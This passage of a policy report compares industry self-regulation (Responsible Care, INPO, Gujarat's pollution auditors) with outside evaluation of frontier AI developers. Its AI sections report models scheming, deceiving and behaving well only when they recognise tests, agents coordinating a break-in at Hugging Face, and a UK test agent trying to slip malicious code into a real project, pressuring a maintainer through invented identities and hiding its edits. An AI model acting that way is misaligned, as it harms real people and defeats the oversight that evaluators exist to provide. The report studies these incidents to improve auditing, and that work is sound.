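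### Adding outside auditors

The association replaced the codes with a new management system in 2002 and required outside certification from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that partly credits his research with Lenox for the programme's improvement.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the scheme in an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The published version (2019) uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. It finds no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made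 a similar comparison across 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

One likely reason is that the standard auditors apply requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but sets no limit on its emissions. An honest auditor can therefore certify a plant that pollutes as much as it did three years ago. The White House Accord has the same weakness.

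Other explanations are possible. By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members already had to do much of what the auditors checked. Certifying a management system may also sometimes help. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies that found larger cuts in pollution at plants certified to ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certificate.

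### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to police itself as well. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. It also watched the plant's operators do simulator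 exercises.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives (26 in 2011) and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO congratulates the sites with a 1 in front of everyone at the conference dinner, but the public never sees the grades.

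Utilities fund INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million, which allowed it to match industry salaries. This funding resembles the auditee-pays arrangement, but a utility cannot pick its inspectors or move to a more lenient firm, so INPO does not have to please any single client. It could still be too lenient with the industry as a whole, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned its impartiality for that reason.

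A poor grade also costs money. Utilities insure their plants against damage, clean-up costs and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer's staff can read the grades at INPO's office, though they may not take copies, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. None had ever tried, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. Higher premiums are a moderate penalty that INPO's members can expect for a poor grade, like the middle steps of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

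The most severe penalties come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported such problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the problems remained in 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company then proposed a restart plan, which an INPO panel condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, utilities took INPO much more seriously.

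### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have become much safer since INPO began. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the industry and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

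It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time. The accident also led to stricter government oversight and frightened the utilities' managers. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement, and they probably reinforced each other. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

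The absence of another meltdown in the United States is weaker evidence than it may seem, because meltdowns are rare. If one happened on average every 3,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 100 reactors would still have a 37% chance of going thirty years without one. The figures for shutdowns and radiation are more informative because those events happen more often.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

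In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a bulging lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

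GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, concentrates on the NRC's mistakes. NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid but did not understand what they meant. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a "good performer" and so inspected it less. In 2001, after similar cracks appeared at another plant, the NRC asked operators to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until March. The NRC considered ordering a shutdown but compromised on mid-February, although its own estimate of the risk was above the level it normally accepted.

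INPO's part in the failure is harder to judge because its inspection reports and grades are secret. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on what had happened at other plants. Passing on lessons from one plant to others is one of INPO's main jobs. INPO later wrote a confidential report on the incident, which Ideastream Public Media (2002) said was leaked to the press.

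Secrecy encourages utilities to be frank with INPO's inspectors, but it also makes the inspectors' mistakes hard to see. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found that INPO knew of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

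### Could frontier AI developers copy INPO?

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms in the 1990s | Every nuclear utility, 26 in 2011 |
| What one company's accident does to the others | Damages their reputation | Could stop the whole industry |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems from 2005 | About 20 technical experts visit each site every two years |
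| Cost of a poor result | Pressure from other executives | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, possible shutdown |
| Regulator's part | None in the programme itself | Hears about serious problems and can close a plant |

Frontier AI has few enough companies for a body like INPO. Only six signed the White House Accord. But the leading Chinese developers would be outside it, and newcomers might be too. INPO now has this problem with newcomers. Camacho reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, and that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the startups regard membership as red tape designed for older, larger plants.

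AI developers also have less reason to fear each other's accidents than nuclear companies do. Three Mile Island held back the expansion of American nuclear power for more than three decades, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors. After the break-ins of summer 2026, AI developers kept selling their models. Customers who no longer trust one developer can switch to another, so a small accident might help the developer's rivals. A catastrophe could harm every developer, but an industry body that waited for one before acting would be too late to prevent it.

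Inspecting an AI developer would be harder than inspecting a reactor. American reactors use a few familiar designs and stay in one place, so a visit every two years is useful, but AI models change too fast for visits that far apart. INPO's use of experts from other utilities would also be hard to copy, because an OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's models might learn how Google trains them. The offshore drilling industry's regulator raised the same worry about trade secrets when the oil spill commission considered a body like INPO for that industry. An AI body could rely on permanent inspectors instead, but it would have to pay them nearly as much as the developers do.

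Insurance would also be difficult to copy. The nuclear insurer mainly covers damage to the utility's own plant, so both the owner and the insurer have an interest in preventing accidents. When an AI model breaks into another company's systems, the victim suffers most of the damage, and the developer needs insurance for it only if it expects to have to pay compensation. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair premium, because the losses caused by last year's models may be a poor guide to the dangers of the next ones.

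The American government does not license AI models, so an AI industry body could not turn to an equivalent of the NRC when a member ignored it. The Peach Bottom case suggests that this matters a great deal. Even in nuclear power, the regulator's backing for the industry body may be weakening. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture so strong. The chair also calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO's members have cooperated for decades knowing that the NRC was also watching them.

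Competition is probably the largest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers. Most utilities had their own territory and customers when they founded INPO, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing business. Safer operation also made money, since even a simple emergency shutdown now costs about $10 million. An AI developer that delays a release to fix a problem may lose customers to the competitor that helped find it.

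Utilities did not cooperate readily before Three Mile Island either. The oil spill commission cites accounts in which each one behaved like an "island unto itself". INPO also survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so local monopolies may have mattered more for starting it than for keeping it going. AI developers could begin with the INPO practices that reveal the least about each company. For example, INPO removes a plant's name from the lessons of an inspection before sharing them with other utilities. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is a start, but the Forum's members have not agreed to let an inspector look for problems they fail to report.

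## Outside evaluators invited by AI companies

Several frontier developers already let outsiders test their models and read internal safety documents, and the White House Accord's call for outside auditors builds on this practice. The developers grant this access by private agreement, so evaluators cannot demand to see more than the company chooses to show.

### The evaluators

METR, a non-profit in California, tests how well AI models work on their own and reviews developers' arguments that a model is safe. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in detecting deception by models, such as only pretending to follow instructions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both as outside testers, along with the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the British and American government institutes. Another developer said it used outside organisations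 but preferred not to name them.

The field is small, and all the specialised organisations together probably employ a few hundred people on frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less.

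METR is funded by donations, and developers have given it free access to their models. A company that dislikes METR's findings has no fee to withhold but can still deny it access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lead a company to cut off access. In the deterrence formula, that pressure lowers q, the chance that a checker finds a problem and reports it.

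### Three assessments

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo tested an early version. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic kept training the model and published Apollo's advice in its own safety report. Anthropic said the problem was largely gone in later versions, but Apollo's published results covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the improvement.

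METR's reviews of Anthropic start from a document, such as the company's 2025 report arguing that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Both organizations revised their texts several times during the process, according to METR's published summary (2025). A reviewer who saw the full text can at least tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

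Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review a month later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to be changed to match.

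METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of the reassurance therefore came from the release itself, and this evidence would have arrived too late if the model had been dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating research. According to METR, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review, but the argument relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

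Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

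OpenAI had planned to have the investigators on its premises for two days but let them return twice because the first data had gaps, according to a passage that one reader quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Another reader complained that the investigators had to analyse the transcripts with AI, including a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour.

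The more serious limit was the period the inquiry covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a wider range, from 26 June to 13 July. Neither period would include the internal warnings that executives reportedly dismissed months earlier. The outsiders studied how the agents behaved, and OpenAI wrote the account of events before and after.

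OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, and that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator who tested only models intended for release would not have seen it. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

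### Access on the developer's terms

These three cases are better than the norm. In their appendix on current practice, Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers. Those who test a model before release seldom have more than a few weeks, often only days, and rarely see its training data or internal workings. Some also struggle with limits on how many questions they can ask, and a developer may update the model during the test, which makes the earlier results useless.

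Evaluators' contracts with developers are usually confidential, and each developer negotiates its own. Developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and how much of it the public sees. They often decline to rule out training on an evaluator's test questions, so a later model might do well because it was trained on them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

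The industry describes the same arrangement more favourably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, applying different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. It says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible because repeating a test for dangerous abilities is more useful when the model passed it narrowly than when it passed easily. The report also acknowledges that repetition can reveal problems such as scoring errors and results that change when a question is slightly reworded.

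A developer that chooses the time and depth of an evaluation can avoid the questions it least wants answered. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. They would also have auditors assume the worst if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on how to design a valid test. Many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and only asked it questions, which can miss what it does when it has tools and hours to work. Better tests would make any assessment more useful, but they don't determine who decides what to test. On that subject, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* discloses the confidentiality and publication terms the company uses with outside testers, so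 outsiders can at least judge those terms.

In December 2025, METR, Transluce, SecureBio and several other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on an evaluation's result.

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings and about the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

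Krywko interviewed two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise the people they befriend. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and doubted that redactions would be purely technical decisions. INPO's inspectors faced less of this pressure because they left a nuclear plant after two weeks and utilities could not choose them. Chiodo still wants auditors to have plenty of contact with staff, because someone who receives a million documents and no explanation can't get anything done.

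### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these arrangements with audits of the entire developer. The auditor would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions about safety. It would check the hardware because unexplained computing use may point to an undisclosed model. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

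Few audits could examine all this thoroughly, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Higher levels require more access and leave the auditor less to take on trust. The paper's costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume heavy investment in the necessary tools.

| Level | Length | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
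| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team examines one AI system. The team can query several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, interview a few key employees and read some internal documents, but it relies heavily on what the company tells it. In the earlier example of a filter against biological weapons, the team could confirm that the filter worked on the versions supplied, but would have to trust the company's claim that every customer had it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at this level.

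An AAL-2 audit team relies mainly on direct evidence. It reads records of past incidents and decisions, interviews people in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. It might discover that managers had skipped a step before release, or that an engineer had later relaxed a filter. But the team looks at samples, and assumes that they are typical and that the company is not deliberately deceiving it.

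At AAL-3, auditors have access to everything. They stay for years, inspect the models' weights and training data, follow internal safety discussions and review major decisions as managers make them. They also account for the company's computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. These auditors should find a version that one customer received without the filter. A developer could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Someone other than the audited company must pay for an audit at this level.

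AAL-4 applies when the auditor must assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make surprise visits, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this much certainty to trust an agreement on AI safety. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. The White House Accord does not specify how deep its audits must go, so a company could satisfy it with less than AAL-1.

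Audits also need to be updated as the company changes. The paper proposes checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, holding a new review after a major release or incident, and using software to monitor settings that can change at any time. Each certificate would list the model version and safeguards it covers and would lapse if they changed significantly. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should make a certificate lapse. Auditors would spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold were too low, but a certificate could remain valid after important changes if it were too high.

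### When tests mislead

METR's objection to Anthropic's tests also applies to outside evaluators. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand. An evaluator who runs 3,000 realistic conversations has about a 95% chance of catching it. If the model recognises nine out of ten of those conversations as tests and behaves well in them, the chance drops to 26%. An evaluator who didn't know the model was recognising tests would report a clean result with far too much confidence.

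In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models identical tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect. Chiodo proposes sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new dangers.

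Evaluators' results can be misleading even if a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. An overloaded provider may temporarily substitute a weaker version without telling anyone, so the evaluator underestimates what the intended model can do. Failing to find a dangerous ability also never proves that the model lacks it, since someone with more time or skill might bring it out.

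More money would solve some of these problems, but qualified people are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can properly check that part of the work. Most people who could fill those roles already work for AI developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under supervision. This keeps useful knowledge in the audit but makes it somewhat less independent.

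### Government testing without compulsion

Government institutes have public funding and can use classified knowledge about weapons, but in Britain and the United States they too have needed the developer's permission to test its models. In December 2024 the British institute and the American one, since renamed CAISI, reported on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Before the model's release, they measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' early testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024 and made more in May 2026.

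President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 widened the government's role but kept participation voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier outline asked for 90 days. Agencies develop classified tests, and the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models qualify. The order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval for AI products. Testers who found a serious danger before release could warn the developer, but the order would not let them stop the release.

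Trump had cancelled the signing of a similar order in May because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the version he signed. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the order gave the head of the NSA. He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

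A month's access allows roughly an AAL-1 audit, which would be enough to find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests but hardly enough to learn whether a company follows its own rules. Ninety days would have given testers time to follow up surprising results, but it would also have been a long delay in an industry where a rival may release a better model within weeks.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August. It then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration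 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

The 28 signatories of the coalition letter from ARI, an advocacy group, range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and makes regulatory capture more likely. They also fear it could let the government restrict public access to a model. The order seems to rule that out, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the framework's text. The signatories accept that some details should stay secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, but this is no reason to hide who runs the tests, how they choose models or what happens after a bad result.

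### The British test that targeted real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but a human maintainer refused the code.

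The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent had left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented it.

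The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Both steps were common practice, but the institute had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Some agents also received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, though others misbehaved with correct instructions.

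Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the institute had not previously realised that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. When the institute published its report, it could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

Deep access therefore carries a risk that proposals for better audits must address. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards, which is more dangerous than any system a customer has. Private evaluators have had accidents too. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a fictional company in one of its tests a name that matched a real web domain.

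The institute told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and how quickly testers must report an incident. The institute now requires a specific reason for any internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent during a test. It also asked METR to review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover when the institute announced it.

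## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for fees, but it is hard to tell how much this affects their findings. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence of how such dependence affects auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. About half the factories were assigned an auditor they did not choose or pay, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own. Independent teams then repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

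### Auditors that factories chose and paid

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting factories, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). An auditor visits each factory in three seasons, for about a day each time, measures its pollution, and reports to the owner and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

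Factories paid their own auditors, and the court had tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm had to stop auditing a factory after three years. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Owners and auditors told the economists that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price in the study was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board ignored them, but lost.

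### The new system

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. The economists randomly chose 233 for the new system, which changed four things:

1. **Who chose the auditor.** The economists assigned auditors at random, and owners had to accept them. A reputation for leniency no longer won an auditor any business.
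2. **Who paid.** Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. **Who checked the auditor.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **What accuracy earned.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

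Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Nobody had warned the auditors there, and the board never saw the results.

### Readings just below the limit

The auditors and colleges measured three air pollutants (sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and airborne particles) and several water pollutants, including ammonia and dissolved solids. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit.

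This bunching looks suspicious but does not prove fraud, because owners might have run their filters just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most factories could barely meet. In either case the colleges' readings would have bunched too, but only 19% of them fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of factories as over the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

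The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, but writing down a plausible number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, by colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All readings over the limit, by auditors | 16% | 33% |
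| All readings over the limit, by colleges | 44% | 38% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 31), or about 80%. In the deterrence formula, the reform raised q, the chance that a checker finds and reports a breach. Judging by the table, auditors reported a little over a third of violations under the old system and more than four-fifths under the new one.

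The result does not seem to be due to better auditors being more willing to join the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories that had not chosen them than at factories that had. The evidence from comparing these firms' readings with the colleges' is weaker. The gap between the two was still smaller under the new system, but a change that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the reform did nothing.

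About 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the dirtiest ones did not file. The share was similar in both groups, and the results on false compliance barely changed when the economists adjusted for the kinds of factories that failed to report.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 of the factories, including ones that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings for a pollutant). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that helped run the experiment, reports a 28% reduction.

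This estimate is much less certain than the one for honest reporting. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The economists argue against capping because those factories had bad records and their other readings were also high. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

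The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them were so far over the limit that they could improve a lot and still break the law. For example, the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water removes from a river, was 30 milligrams per litre. Factories whose waste water got no further treatment averaged 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave that average at about 148.

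The other factories probably changed so little because owners slightly over the limit had little to fear from the board, even if their auditor was honest. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when they found more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers tentative. The costs include new pollution equipment but not the expense of running it, and the value of cleaner air and water is hard to estimate.

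### Why more inspections achieved little

The same four economists ran another experiment with the board at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at a group of factories, choosing at random which factories got the extra visits. Compliance rose only slightly. Some factories just above the limit moved just below it, but pollution did not fall much.

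Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an article on the experiment, explains that most factories had installed the filters the board required, and that the filters worked well when owners ran them. The extra inspections found no more factories at five or ten times the limit, because the board already knew about many of these and visited them often. The additional violators were mostly milder cases, which the board rarely punished. In the deterrence formula, p doubled, but F was close to zero for an average factory.

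The economists estimate that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the board chooses which plants to inspect as when the plants are chosen at random. Random inspections don't use what the board knows about who is likely to be cheating. The case for assigning auditors at random still holds, because it stops owners from picking a lenient one.

The results of the two experiments don't fully fit together. If the board already knew which factories were the dirtiest, it is unclear why honest audits would have worried those factories' owners. The board's knowledge may have been too rough. Its inspectors saw a factory for only about half an hour at a time, and an owner could perhaps dismiss one bad reading as an accident, which would be harder after three honest audit visits in a year. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

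### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and the repeated measurements, because every factory in the new system got all three from the start. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeated measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If owners could still choose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

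Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. But the economists did not randomly assign the bonuses, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

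Gujarat later adopted only some of the trial's reforms. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but the court did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials read the audit reports but nobody repeated the measurements. The 80% fall in false reports therefore came from a stricter system than the one Gujarat now has.

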